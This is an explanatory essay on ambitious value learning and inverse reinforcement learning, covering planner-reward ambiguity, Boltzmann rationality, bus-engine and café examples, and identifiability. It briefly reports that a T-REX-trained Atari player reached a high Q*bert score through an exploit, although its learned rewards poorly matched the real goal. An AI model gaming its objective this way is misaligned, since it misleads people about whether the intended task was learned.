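# Ambitious value learning: inferring what people want and how their planning falls short

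## Inferring what someone wants from what they do

Ambitious value learning is a proposal for giving a machine goals without anyone having to write them down. The machine would study how people behave, infer both what they value and how imperfectly they pursue it, and then pursue those values without the imperfections. If that worked, the machine could satisfy human values better than people do, which it could not do by only imitating them.

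Most of the tools come from inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning that infers goals from actions, and from older work in economics that estimates preferences from choices. Steinhardt and Evans, two machine-learning researchers, give the computer scientist Stuart Russell the main credit for proposing these tools as a way to teach human values to machines far more powerful than any person. They also stress that nobody observes values directly, so an observer has to infer them from behaviour.

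### A decision problem with the goal left out

Both fields describe a person's situation as a Markov decision process, a model of someone who acts repeatedly in a world that responds partly by chance. Apart from the goal, the model consists of a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, and a transition function T(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. In Steinhardt and Evans's example of a driver, the states are the possible positions and orientations of the car, the actions are the signals to the wheel and pedals, and the transition function is the physics of the car. "Markov" means that the present state contains everything about the past that affects what happens next.

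Rust's (1987) *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, a favourite example among economists, modelled the decisions of Harold Zurcher, superintendent of maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. According to Iskhakov's teaching notes on the model, each bus came into the shop once a month, and Zurcher chose between ordinary maintenance and replacing the engine. The state is the mileage on the engine, which rises by a somewhat random amount each month and returns to zero when the engine is replaced.

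A *policy* is a rule for what to do in every state, such as "replace the engine once it passes 200,000 miles". It covers even mileages that no bus has reached, and it can be random, giving each action a probability. A *reward function* R(s, a) gives a number for how much the person values taking action a in state s. Zurcher's might be the negative of the month's repair bill, minus a penalty for anything else he disliked, such as a bus breaking down with passengers aboard.

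The *value* of a policy, J(π), is the total reward it can expect over time. Usually a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 shrinks each reward a little more for every period of delay. To plan well, a person has to compare actions by their whole future and not just by this month's reward. The standard device is the Q-function, the value of taking action a now and acting as well as possible ever after:

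Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, a′)

The sum runs over the possible next states s′, and the maximum over the actions a′ available there. Q appears on both sides, but the equation has exactly one solution when γ is below 1. *Optimal planning* means finding that solution and then choosing an action with the highest Q in each state.

In a made-up example, a bus with a worn engine has four months left before the company scraps it. Keeping the engine costs $4,000 a month in repairs, or $16,000 in all. Replacing it now costs $11,000 this month and $1,000 in each of the other three, or $14,000 in all. Waiting a month and then replacing it costs $17,000, more than either. Without discounting, and in thousands of dollars, Q(keep) is −16 and Q(replace) is −14. The optimal planner replaces the engine, even though that costs much more this month.

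*Regret* is the value, measured by the true reward function, that a person loses by following a given policy instead of the best one. A superintendent who cares only about cost and keeps the worn engine has a regret of 2, meaning $2,000. Regret depends on the reward function, so someone with other concerns might have no regret from keeping the same engine.

### Running the problem backwards

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from a policy, or a sample of someone's behaviour, and searches for the reward function, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for a good policy, typically by trial and error. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) gives some typical cases: workers choosing between job offers, physicians choosing treatments and expert pilots flying helicopters. In each case, the log contains states, actions and the states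 that followed, but no rewards.

The Bayesian version of the problem is the easiest to reason about. The observer begins with a prior probability for each candidate reward function and updates it on the behaviour of the person under observation, the *demonstrator*:

P(R | behaviour) ∝ P(R) × P(behaviour | R)

For a record of states and actions, the last factor (the likelihood) is the probability that a person with reward function R would take the recorded action in each state, multiplied over all the steps.

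A reward function on its own doesn't determine how likely a person is to take an action. The observer also needs a *planner*, a function that takes in a reward function and returns a policy, to describe how the person acts on what they want. Steinhardt and Evans use the policy that would be optimal under the reward function, usually with some noise added. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call the planner a behavioural model and point out that every IRL algorithm has to assume one.

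In the bus example, this choice changes what the observer learns, even with the same prior and evidence. Suppose the observer starts with two equally likely hypotheses about the superintendent. On the first, he cares only about cost. On the second, he also hates taking a bus off the road for an engine swap and would pay $4,000 to avoid it, so replacing the engine scores −18 and keeping it scores −16. The observer then sees him keep the engine. If the superintendent plans optimally, this rules out the first hypothesis, because an optimal planner who cared only about cost would have replaced the engine. If he is short-sighted and looks only at this month's bill, he would keep the engine on either hypothesis, so the observer learns nothing about which is true.

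Perfect optimality is also a brittle assumption. One slip by the demonstrator gives the true reward function a likelihood of zero, and no amount of later evidence can bring it back. The usual remedy is *noisy rationality*, also known as Boltzmann rationality:

P(a | s) ∝ exp(β Q(s, a))

Every action has some chance, and better actions have exponentially more. The number β sets how sharply the person discriminates. At β = 0 all actions are equally likely, and as β grows the policy approaches the optimal one. With two options only the gap between their Q-values matters. For the superintendent who cares only about cost, the gap is 2 in favour of replacing. At β = 0.5 the odds of replacing are exp(1) to 1, about 2.7 to 1, so he replaces the engine 73% of the time. At β = 2 the odds are exp(4) to 1, about 55 to 1, and he replaces it 98% of the time. (β depends on the units. Count in dollars instead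 of thousands of dollars, and it has to shrink by a factor of a thousand to describe the same person.)

Here is what the observer concludes after seeing him keep the engine once, under each of these planners.

| Planner the observer assumes | Chance of keeping the engine if only cost matters | Chance of keeping it if time off the road matters too | Resulting probability that time off the road matters |
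| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Optimal | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Noisy, β = 2 | 2% | 98% | 98% |
| Noisy, β = 0.5 | 27% | 73% | 73% |
| Short-sighted | 100% | 100% | 50% |

Under noisy rationality, people make mistakes at random, and the worse a mistake is, the less often they make it. So the model doesn't fit someone who reliably neglects the future.

Maximum causal entropy, a model closely related to Boltzmann rationality, adds a bonus to the reward for keeping one's choices random. Skalse and Abate motivate it with a traveller who takes a direct train over a slightly faster route with several changes, because the faster route goes badly wrong if one connection fails. A Boltzmann planner rates each option as if it would make no mistakes afterwards, while a maximum causal entropy planner accounts for the randomness of its later choices. Most IRL algorithms assume one of these two planners or an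 optimal one.

### From revealed preference to inverse reinforcement learning

In 1938, before machine learning existed, the economist Paul Samuelson introduced "revealed preference", the idea of inferring what people prefer from what they choose. According to Econlib's *Paul Anthony Samuelson*, he wanted to tell from a consumer's choices whether a change in prices had left that consumer better off. If shoppers buy one basket of goods when they could have afforded another, they are taken to prefer the first. The method doesn't allow for mistakes, so a shopper who buys the wrong jar by accident is counted as preferring it.

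Rust's bus paper extended the approach to choices whose consequences unfold over time. Economists call this field dynamic discrete choice. To estimate the reward function, an outer loop proposes parameters, an inner loop solves the planning problem those parameters imply, and the outer loop then adjusts the parameters to make the recorded choices more probable.

Rust also used the model to test whether Zurcher planned ahead at all. Rust compared a monthly discount factor of 0, at which nothing beyond the current month counts, with one of 0.9999, and concluded that the data "clearly reject" the short-sighted version. But Ferrall (2021), in *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?*, notes that the p-value was 0.053, and on reprocessing the raw data found two types of error in the original analysis and a corrected p-value of 0.078. Neither figure rules out the short-sighted version by the common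 5% standard. So even in a founding case of the field, with one man, one kind of decision and a simple model, it is hard to tell from the record how far ahead Zurcher was looking.

In machine learning, the problem dates from Russell (1998), *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out which reward functions make a given policy optimal and offered three algorithms for choosing one. Two of them need the entire policy, while the third needs only a finite set of observed trajectories. Many reward functions fit any given policy, so the algorithms favour one that separates the observed policy as widely as possible from other policies. Ng and Russell presented this as a natural heuristic, but it isn't evidence about what the demonstrator wants.

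*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys both lines of work and shows that they developed separately but arrived at much the same mathematics. They start from different accounts of why people in the same observed situation act differently. In the economists' account, each person chooses optimally, but the observer can't see all of their reasons. If each Q(s, a) is given a private random shock from a lopsided, bell-like distribution called the Gumbel, and the person picks the action with the largest total, then the probability of choosing a is exactly exp(Q(s, a)) divided by the sum of exp(Q(s, a′)) over all actions a′. This is the noisy-rationality formula with β = 1.

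In the machine-learning account, which has no hidden reasons, the person picks the probabilities q that maximise the average of Q plus the entropy of q, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are. Setting the derivative to zero gives Q(s, a) − log q(a) = constant, so q(a) is again proportional to exp(Q(s, a)). Kang proves that the match extends to whole sequences of decisions. When the shocks and the entropy bonus are on matching scales, the same reward function and discount factor produce the same policy under both accounts, so no amount of behavioural data can distinguish them.

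This hardly matters for predicting behaviour, but it matters a good deal for a machine meant to correct people's errors. Suppose a commuter who normally takes the train drives one morning. On the economists' account, the commuter had a private reason and chose correctly. Rawat and Rust point out that Bayesian IRL, as Ramachandran and Amir formulated it in 2007, treats such a departure as a failure to optimise. A machine that "fixed" the commuter's behaviour would be helping if the choice was a mistake, but overriding a real preference if the commuter had a private reason.

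Economists and machine-learning researchers also use the reward function for different purposes. Economists mostly want to predict what people would do under conditions nobody has tried. Rawat and Rust describe a study of the Danish car market that estimated buyers' preferences under the existing high tax on new cars, then computed the effects of other tax rates. It found that lowering that tax and raising the fuel tax would leave most citizens better off, bring in more revenue and cut carbon emissions. Machine-learning researchers mostly want a system that acts well. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of fitted a model of travellers' route preferences, with 360 million parameters, to 110 million Google Maps trips, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%.

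### The person as a planner applied to a reward function

Both lines of research assume that the demonstrator chooses more or less rationally. Rawat and Rust doubt that this holds in general. They argue that if AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and Go, beats every human player, people are evidently not perfect optimisers. They find relatively little work on inferring the rewards of people who plan badly.

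To state that problem, write the person as a planner p applied to a reward function R, so that the observed policy is

π = p(R)

The function p covers everything between what a person wants and what they do, including random slips, short-sightedness, false beliefs and habits. Optimal planning is one such function, which we can call opt. Others are noisy rationality at a given β and looking only at this month's bill. Standard IRL fixes p in advance and solves for R, whereas ambitious value learning has to find both. It looks for a *planner-reward pair* (p, R) compatible with the behaviour, meaning that p(R) = π, then discards p and has the machine follow opt(R).

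The possible gain is the demonstrator's regret, J(opt(R)) − J(p(R)), with both values measured by R. For a short-sighted superintendent who cares only about cost, the regret on the worn engine is $2,000. An observer who assumed he planned optimally would conclude that he dislikes taking buses off the road, and would build a machine that also keeps the worn engines.

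## How a learner could do better than the people it learns from

Shah (2018), in *What is ambitious value learning?*, treats the idea as a possible solution to the *specification problem*, which is to define what we would want an AI system to do. Defining the behaviour is a smaller job than producing it, so a specification can count as a solution even if it is hopelessly impractical to compute, as long as it determines in theory what the system would do.

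Shah allows the learner unlimited computing power and unlimited data. The learner can even put someone in a simulated world of any complexity, with false memories of their life so far, and watch what they do. It uses this data to infer an explicit utility function, which can score whole histories, and the machine then maximises the function's expected value. Shah's reason for learning the function instead of writing it by hand is that small errors in a handwritten goal can lead to bad results, while machine learning is good at finding the right hypothesis among a vast number of wrong ones.

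These assumptions leave out several practical problems. A real machine might act on its estimate before the estimate has settled, meet situations unlike any it learned from, or get stuck on a poor solution. Ambitious value learning could succeed on Shah's terms without solving these problems.

Shah defined ambitious value learning at the start of a series of essays meant to argue that it is difficult and probably the wrong thing to aim for. In a 2020 interview with Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI safety research, Shah said he had once worked on it because he expected a superintelligent system to look like a maximiser of expected utility, which would leave only the utility function to choose. By the time of the interview, he no longer agreed with that.

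### Imitation and narrow value learning

The simplest way to learn from people is to copy them. Behavioural cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, fits a policy to their recorded states and actions. At best, it reproduces the demonstrator's policy exactly and so has the same regret.

Much of inverse reinforcement learning also aims to imitate the demonstrator. The algorithm looks for a reward function that makes the demonstrations look close to optimal, and a machine that maximises this function behaves much like the demonstrator. Inferring a reward function can still be better than copying directly, because it may need fewer demonstrations and may carry over a little better to new situations. A reader of Shah's essays gave an example. Suppose a person does X half the time and Y half the time, and the machine can learn how to do X but not Y. A machine that copies the person does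 X half the time and something crazy the other half. A machine that infers rewards can conclude that X is fairly good, since the person keeps doing it, and always do X. It avoids the mistakes it would make attempting Y, but it hasn't found anything better than what the person does.

In *What is narrow value learning?* (2019), Shah classes imitation as *narrow* value learning, meaning getting the behaviour we want in some limited domain without expecting it to extend to new circumstances. Some narrow methods can still outperform people. A supervisor can often judge whether a machine did something well even if she couldn't have done it herself, so a machine that learns from her judgements can become better at the task than she is. Domains also vary in breadth, from what someone likes to eat to what they want out of life. In the broadest domain, Shah's narrow value learning becomes ambitious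 value learning plus some practical way of producing the behaviour.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, also uses "ambitious" and "narrow" to describe how far ahead the learned goals reach. In Arbital's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, the AI at the ambitious end learns someone's preferences about very long-term outcomes. It could keep pursuing that person's goals after they die, and over months or years it might pursue quite different subgoals from the ones they would have picked. At the narrow end, it learns the person's subgoals, such as scheduling an appointment.

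A program that only copies how someone schedules appointments is a narrow value learner by Shah's definition but arguably not by Christiano's, because it need not learn any goal. Shah thinks the two definitions refer to the same thing, since a program that copied the person well enough would have to learn their subgoals.

### The argument for exceeding human performance

The argument assumes that people have values and that their behaviour partly expresses them. For example, a superintendent who runs some engines too long still reveals something about how he weighs repairs against new engines. The assumption would be false if people had no values of the required kind, or if their behaviour were too loosely connected to those values.

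The learner also has to be able to tell people's errors from their values. That means recovering both the planner p and the reward function R from the policy they produce together, which is where nearly all the difficulty lies.

If the learner infers the person's true reward function R, then planning better than the person will, almost by definition, earn more reward, even if the machine's planning isn't perfect. The most the machine can gain is the person's regret, which is above zero whenever their way of planning loses them any reward. This argument doesn't guarantee a good result from a machine that plans well for a reward function slightly different from R.

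Shah's *Future directions for ambitious value learning* (2018) adds the premise that if safe methods can't exceed human performance, people will probably use unsafe methods that can, because of the economic incentives. If this forecast about companies and governments is right, a safe method that only matches people isn't good enough. For example, a bus company might have to choose between a program that copies its superintendent and one that runs the fleet for much less money. It would have an obvious reason to choose the second, even if nobody quite knew what else that program would do. I would be surprised if the forecast failed entirely, but it supports any safe method that outperforms people, including learning from a supervisor's judgements, so it isn't a special reason for inferring values from behaviour.

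### Two cafés and a pit

In a made-up example, someone starts walking from a road junction in a town with two cafés and an open pit. The walk ends when they reach either café or the pit. Standing still gives a reward of 0, steps carry no penalty, and future rewards are not discounted.

| Place | Worth | Steps from junction 1 | Steps from junction 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Café A | 4 | 1 | 2 |
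| Café B | 10 | 3 | 1 |
| Pit | −10 | 3 | 2 |

The person sees only two steps ahead. At junction 1 they can see only café A, so they go there and get 4. At junction 2 they can see all three places, so they choose B and get 10. Their regret is 6 at the first junction and 0 at the second.

An imitator that starts from junction 1 goes to A and earns 4.

A learner that assumes optimal planning can explain both of the person's choices only by rating the cafés equal. The person chose A over B at junction 1, which implies that A is worth at least as much as B, and chose B over A at junction 2, which implies the reverse. Starting from junction 1, the learner therefore has no reason to prefer either café, and if it breaks the tie by taking the shorter walk, it earns 4, the same as the imitator.

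From the choice at junction 1, a learner that knows about the two-step limit infers only that A beats standing still, because B was too far away for the person to consider. At junction 2, the person could consider both A and B and picked B, so the learner infers that B beats A, leaving ties aside. It then plans all three steps from junction 1, walks to B and earns 10, although it has never seen anyone make that walk.

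The learner still doesn't know how much better café B is than café A. Knowing their order is enough here because steps carry no penalty. If each step subtracted 3.5 from the total, then from junction 1 café A would net 0.5 and café B would net −0.5, and the person would have been right to choose A. A learner that knew only the order couldn't tell these two cases apart.

The choices didn't establish the two-step limit either, because other explanations fit them just as well, such as a person who likes whichever café is nearer.

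### The easy goal inference problem

In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, Christiano isolates this difficulty by assuming that the learner has unlimited computation and the person's complete policy, a table of what they would do after any sequence of observations. The problem is to find any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. It is "easy" only in the sense that data and computing power are not limited. Christiano considered it wide open, and very tough even when the person makes fairly simple decisions in a toy world.

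The table predicts the person perfectly, so a machine that acts on it will do whatever the person would have done, including walking to café A from junction 1. Machine learning normally treats a more accurate model as a better one, and by that standard the table can't be improved. Any improvement over imitation has to come from the error model, which Christiano calls "the main affair". The error model determines which parts of the person's behaviour the machine should keep and which it should drop.

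Christiano doubts that anyone can simply write down a model of human error. The models in use were mostly variations on random noise, whereas human decisions come out of a mess of interacting processes that evolution shaped for reproduction. A principled answer to what the brain is optimising would probably be something like "reproductive success", which isn't what anyone hoped to learn. He expects describing how people fall short of their goals to be about as hard as describing their behaviour completely. Simple error models work in narrow domains where people are roughly rational, such as driving from one place to another, but he thinks they probably won't work for designing a city or running a company.

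Proposals that seem to need no error model usually contain one. A reader of Shah's 2018 essay suggested first finding out how people would like to live while they work out their values, then learning the utility function only from lives like that. Shah replied that this amounts to an error model in which people can be wrong in anything they do except talking about how they want their lives to go, though the reader expected to be wrong when talking about that as well.

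### Where the improvement came from

Machines have already outdone the people and programs they learned from, in quite a few experiments. An early success on complicated tasks was T-REX, which Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, tested on eight Atari video games. For each game it had twelve demonstrations by partly trained programs, most of them poor players, and a ranking of the twelve from worst to best by the game's real score. T-REX fitted a reward function to the ranking. If r(τ) is the total reward of a stretch of play τ, the model gives the probability that τ₂ ranks above τ₁ as

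exp(r(τ₂)) / (exp(r(τ₁)) + exp(r(τ₂)))

This is the noisy-rationality formula again, but it now describes whoever does the ranking, and the player can be arbitrarily bad. A new player trained on the fitted rewards beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games and more than doubled its score in four. In Breakout it scored 221, against 32 for the best demonstration. In Hero, the only game where it did worse, it scored 0 against 13,235.

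The extra information came from the ranking. Without one, a reward function of zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal, but a single pair with a clear winner rules that function out. The ranking didn't have to be very accurate. Brown and colleagues collected comparisons from online workers that agreed with the real scores between 63% and 88% of the time, and T-REX still beat the demonstrator in five games. On simulated robots, they also tried ranking the demonstrations by date, assuming that a learner's later attempts are better, and the results were mostly comparable to those from the true ranking.

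A high score doesn't prove that T-REX learned the goal. In Q*bert, the learned rewards matched the real score poorly, yet the player trained on them scored 32,346, while the best demonstration scored 800. It scored so high because it had found a repeatable way to make an enemy jump off the edge of the board.

Instead of a ranking, a learner can start out knowing which features are good and which are bad. Brown and colleagues cite a 2008 proof by Syed and Schapire that, when the reward is built from known features, this is enough to find a policy guaranteed to outperform the demonstrator. *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (2025) uses this kind of knowledge. It describes each attempt by a list of features where lower is better, and aims for a policy that scores lower than the demonstrations on every feature by a margin. Someone has to decide beforehand that lower is better for those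 features.

The experiment most like the café example is by Li, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human*. People controlled a robot arm with a joystick that moved it along only one axis at a time. A robot that copied them took 100 seconds to pick up and place an object, while one trained with the researchers' method took 12. The method assumes that the demonstrator reaches the right goal and does as well as the joystick allows. It rewards the robot for getting closer to the goal rather than for matching individual movements, and it measures closeness by how much of the demonstration was left at each point. The robot can then use movements the joystick didn't allow. So the researchers supplied an error model, and it was correct because they knew exactly what was holding people back. As they acknowledge, the method also needs a task with a definite end.

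Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, trained a model on examples of behaviour paired with the rewards behind it, an advantage that ordinary IRL doesn't have. On simulated robot tasks, the model could infer rewards from arbitrarily bad demonstrations as accurately as those demonstrations allowed. In *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations* (Zhao, Yu and Bossens, 2025), the learner outperformed its demonstrators in Atari games and simulated robotics, partly because it was rewarded for exploring states that the demonstrations never reached. That reward contains no information about what the demonstrator wanted, so it helps only where exploring happens to lead to higher scores.

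### Outvoting the mistakes

Language models look like a counterexample to Christiano's claim, because they learn by imitation yet know more than any one of the people who wrote their training text. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Transcendence* that exact imitation can't explain this, at least when every expert answers every kind of question equally often. A perfect imitator gives each answer with the average of the experts' probabilities. Expected reward is linear in those probabilities, so the imitator's expected reward is the average of the experts' and can't exceed that of the best expert.

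The imitator can do better than the people it learns from by choosing its answers less randomly. A model normally picks its answers at random according to the probabilities it has learned, but at a low *temperature* it nearly always picks the most likely one, which amounts to a majority vote among the experts. Zhang and colleagues trained chess models on games by players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 or 1500. At a temperature close to zero, the models trained on the 1000 and 1300 groups played at a rating of around 1500, well above anyone they had learned from. Most of the gain came from a small share of positions, the kind where a weak player might blunder.

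The third model didn't outperform the players it learned from. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 plays like a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500 player doesn't play like a 2000 player who makes random mistakes. The moves in the stronger players' games were also less varied, which left less for a vote to correct.

Majority voting has its own error model, in which the common choice is right and the rare ones are mistakes. This works when people err in different directions. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), 100 simulated experts each knew only 20% of a set of invented facts and made independent errors about the rest. A model trained on their writing got over 80% right. But voting doesn't correct an error that everyone shares, so a hundred walkers who all see only two steps ahead would vote unanimously for café A.

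Abreu and colleagues point out that non-experts often share their misconceptions. A model can still do better than the people it learns from if people write more about the subjects they know, because better-informed answers then make up more of the data. They also describe models that combine facts from different experts to answer questions that none of the experts could. Neither method helps with a mistake that everyone makes about something they deal with every day, and short-sightedness could well be such a mistake.

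### Goals that a machine can check

Some machines outperform people without inferring anyone's values, because somebody can state the goal and check the result. Song, Mittal and Jain (2026), in *Learning Beyond What Humans Can Demonstrate*, chose three robot tasks that skilled operators almost always fail by remote control, such as moving a plate of loose tomatoes without spilling any. A coding agent read a description of each task, wrote rules to block or adjust commands likely to cause a failure, and revised the rules after each round of attempts. The operators' success rate rose from 0–10% to 70–90%, and robots trained on the results succeeded 60–70% of the time. The operators could say what was going wrong even though they could rarely do the tasks unaided, and anyone could check whether tomatoes had spilled.

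Games and mathematics depend least on people for a standard of success. AlphaZero could overtake every human player without learning what anyone wants, because the rules of chess and Go determine who has won. In mathematics, a proof can be written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, so nobody has to study failed attempts to learn what counts as success. No program can check a plan for running a city this way, so the standard has to come from people, and their mistakes come with it.

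Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Imitating the Imperfect*, get unusually close to extracting a standard from behaviour alone. Their learner watches several demonstrators of unknown skill and models each one's record as a mixture of the same good and bad behaviour in different proportions:

record of person i = αᵢ × (optimal behaviour) + (1 − αᵢ) × (suboptimal behaviour)

Here αᵢ is the skill of person i. Because the proportions differ, the learner can train a classifier to guess who took each action, then use its guesses to sort the actions into two groups and estimate each person's skill. In simulated control tasks, this worked even when every demonstrator's skill was between 5% and 15%. The resulting policies did about as well as policies trained on the optimal actions alone.

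But the sorting can't determine which of the two groups is the good one, because swapping the labels and changing every αᵢ to 1 − αᵢ leaves the model's fit to the data unchanged. Pan and colleagues have to ask an expert, but one answer is enough to identify the good group.

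## What behaviour leaves undecided

Even if an observer knew exactly what someone would do in every situation, more than one reward function would fit. Some express the same values in different units. Others express different values that produce the same behaviour in the one environment where the observer has watched. Still others fit only because the observer doesn't know how the person plans, and no number of additional environments is guaranteed to rule these out.

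The general question, called *identifiability*, is whether unlimited data of a given kind would single out the true reward function. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguished representational ambiguity, which comes from the choice of units, from experimental ambiguity, which comes from observing behaviour in too few environments. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, added the ambiguity that comes from not knowing the planner.

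### A difference of units

Multiplying a reward function by a positive number, or adding the same constant to the reward of every state, leaves the best policies unchanged in every environment. Multiplying scales the gaps between policies without reordering them. The person receives an added constant c in every period whatever they do, so with a discount factor of γ it adds c + γc + γ²c + …, or c/(1 − γ), to the value of every policy. Someone who values four states at 1, 2, 3 and 4 will therefore plan exactly like someone who values them at 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and a machine would serve both in the same way. Amin and Singh treat these two reward functions as one and rescale every candidate to run from 0 to 1.

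Adding a constant to the reward for each step is sure to leave behaviour unchanged only when every course of action lasts equally long. In the town with two cafés, the walk ends on arrival, so a bonus of 5 for every step would reward dawdling. Under noisy rationality, an observer who knows β can also recover the scale of the reward.

No amount of behaviour can rule out a constant reward function, because it fits anything an optimal planner might do in any number of environments. Amin and Singh set it aside. A person with no preferences could behave in any way, including exactly like a person with strong preferences, so a learner that always recognised when someone had no preferences would have to misread the person with strong ones.

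### Rewards that one environment can't separate

Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025) point out in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* that someone who moves from A to B may like B or dislike A. This ambiguity remains even if the observer knows exactly how the person plans.

In the worn bus engine example, suppose the company will scrap the bus in four months, and the superintendent plans perfectly and doesn't discount future rewards. One hypothesis is that he cares only about cost. The other is that he also gets $8,000 worth of pleasure from fitting a new engine, and an equal amount of displeasure from scrapping a bus with a good engine. Here are his monthly rewards, in thousands of dollars.

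| Plan | If only cost matters | If the thrill and the pang matter too |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Replace now | −11 − 1 − 1 − 1 = −14 | −3 − 1 − 1 − 9 = −14 |
| Wait a month, then replace | −4 − 11 − 1 − 1 = −17 | −4 − 3 − 1 − 9 = −17 |
| Keep the old engine | −4 − 4 − 4 − 4 = −16 | −4 − 4 − 4 − 4 = −16 |

Every plan has the same total on both hypotheses, so he'll do the same thing on both.

This is a case of *potential shaping*. Give each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for every move from s to s′. Over a run of states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the additions come to

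[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

Each later potential is added once and subtracted once, so only the first is left. The person doesn't choose the starting state, so every policy loses the same amount and their ranking doesn't change. In the bus example, the potential is 8 for a bus with a new engine and 0 for a worn or scrapped one.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) introduced potential shaping in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. They wanted to know how a programmer could add hints to a machine's reward function without changing which policies were best. Potential shaping leaves the best policies unchanged whatever the transition function. Apart from rescaling, it is the only change guaranteed to do this without further assumptions about the environment.

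Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, work out how much freedom this leaves when the demonstrator is a maximum causal entropy planner. With n states and k actions, a reward function consists of n × k numbers. The probabilities of the k actions in each state must add up to 1, so the policy supplies only n × (k − 1) independent numbers, and the observer is short by one number per state. With 10 states and 3 actions, for instance, the reward function has 30 unknowns and the policy settles 20. For any function v on the states, exactly one reward function produces the observed policy π and has v as its value function, the total that the person can expect from each state onwards:

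R(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

Here λ is the weight on the entropy bonus, and the sum runs over the next states s′. Since v can be anything, we can't tell from the policy how well off the person expects to be in one state compared with another. The policy mixes what they enjoy now with what they expect later.

Skalse and Abate let the reward depend on the next state as well, which creates another ambiguity. Suppose a minibus stops at café A or café B with equal chance, and someone's choices show that a ride is worth 7 to them. The ride could be worth 4 when it ends at A and 10 when it ends at B, or 0 and 14. The difference doesn't matter while the odds stay even. If the driver starts stopping at A nine times out of ten, the ride is worth 4.6 in the first case and 1.4 in the second.

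Skalse and Abate prove that potential shaping and this kind of redistribution are the only ambiguities when the observer correctly assumes Boltzmann rationality or maximum causal entropy. In the environment where the person was observed, the remaining candidates rank every policy in the same order, so the observer can use any of them. (If the person plans optimally, the candidates can agree on the best policies and still rank the others differently.) Any change to the transition function removes this guarantee, and a change to the discount factor nearly always does too. Even after a slight change, candidates that fit the same behaviour can be the maximum possible distance apart. A machine that can do things the person can't faces this problem, because its extra abilities change what its actions lead to.

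### Watching the same person elsewhere

Observing behaviour in more environments can often remove the ambiguity. The two hypotheses about the superintendent predict different choices for someone who has the same reward function but considers only the current month. If only cost matters, he keeps the engine. If the thrill matters too, replacing the engine gives a reward of −3 this month and keeping it gives −4, so he replaces it.

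Cao and colleagues prove a general version for maximum causal entropy planners. Observing behaviour under the same reward function with two discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments, identifies that function up to a constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains "sufficiently different" in plain terms. Identification fails if the true reward function could be turned into the same wrong one in both environments, using a different potential in each. If no reward function fits both sets of behaviour, some assumption was false, perhaps the one about the planner.

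The proof assumes that rewards depend only on the present state and action. If they can also depend on the next state, only a change of discount factor can distinguish a reward function from one altered by potential shaping, because, as the 1999 proof implies, the two lead to the same behaviour under every transition function. In practice, when the two environments are nearly alike, small errors in estimating the person's policy can cause large errors in the inferred reward function.

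Watching someone approach a deadline can sometimes replace watching them in a second environment. Cao and colleagues show that an observer can work out the reward function from how someone's choices change as the end approaches, if it stays the same over time, the observer knows the reward at the end, and the person's actions lead to varied enough places. For example, an observer who knew that the superintendent felt no pang at the scrapyard could rule out the thrill.

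Amin and Singh give the observer much more power by letting it design the environments. It first pairs up states and lets the person either stay in one for ever or move to the other, which reveals their preference. A single experiment can test many separate pairs, so each round halves the number of candidates for the best state, and further rounds find the worst. In every other state, the observer then lets the person choose between staying for ever and taking a gamble that leads to either the best state or the worst. The odds at which the person switches give the state's value on a scale from 0 to 1. With 1,000 states, ten experiments find the best state, ten find the worst, and seven more measure all the others to within 0.01.

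Nobody has this much control over a real person's surroundings, though Shah's idealised learner does in its simulated worlds. Amin and Singh also tried a more limited version, in which the experimenter could only add walls to a 10-by-10 maze. One square was worth 10 to the simulated agent, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. With a single maze, even the best method they tried typically misjudged the value of at least one square by more than 5. The results were much better when they used a series of mazes, chosen to rule out as many reward functions as possible.

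All of these results depend on assuming the right planner. Amin and Singh assume that the person acts optimally in every environment. If they ran their procedure on someone who reliably chose the worst option available, the experiments would all give clear, consistent answers, but the procedure would infer the opposite of the person's values.

### Every reward function fits every policy

Armstrong and Mindermann assume an observer who already knows the person's whole policy π, so further observation would add nothing. They show in Theorem 1 that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π.

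The proof takes one line. Let p be the planner that returns the policy π whatever reward function it receives. Then p(R) = π for every reward function R.

So a complete record of behaviour rules out no reward function by itself. It hardly restricts the planner either, because any planner that can produce π does so for some reward function (the second half of the theorem). Observing the person in more environments doesn't help, because the planner can take the environment as a second input and return whatever the person does there, regardless of the reward function.

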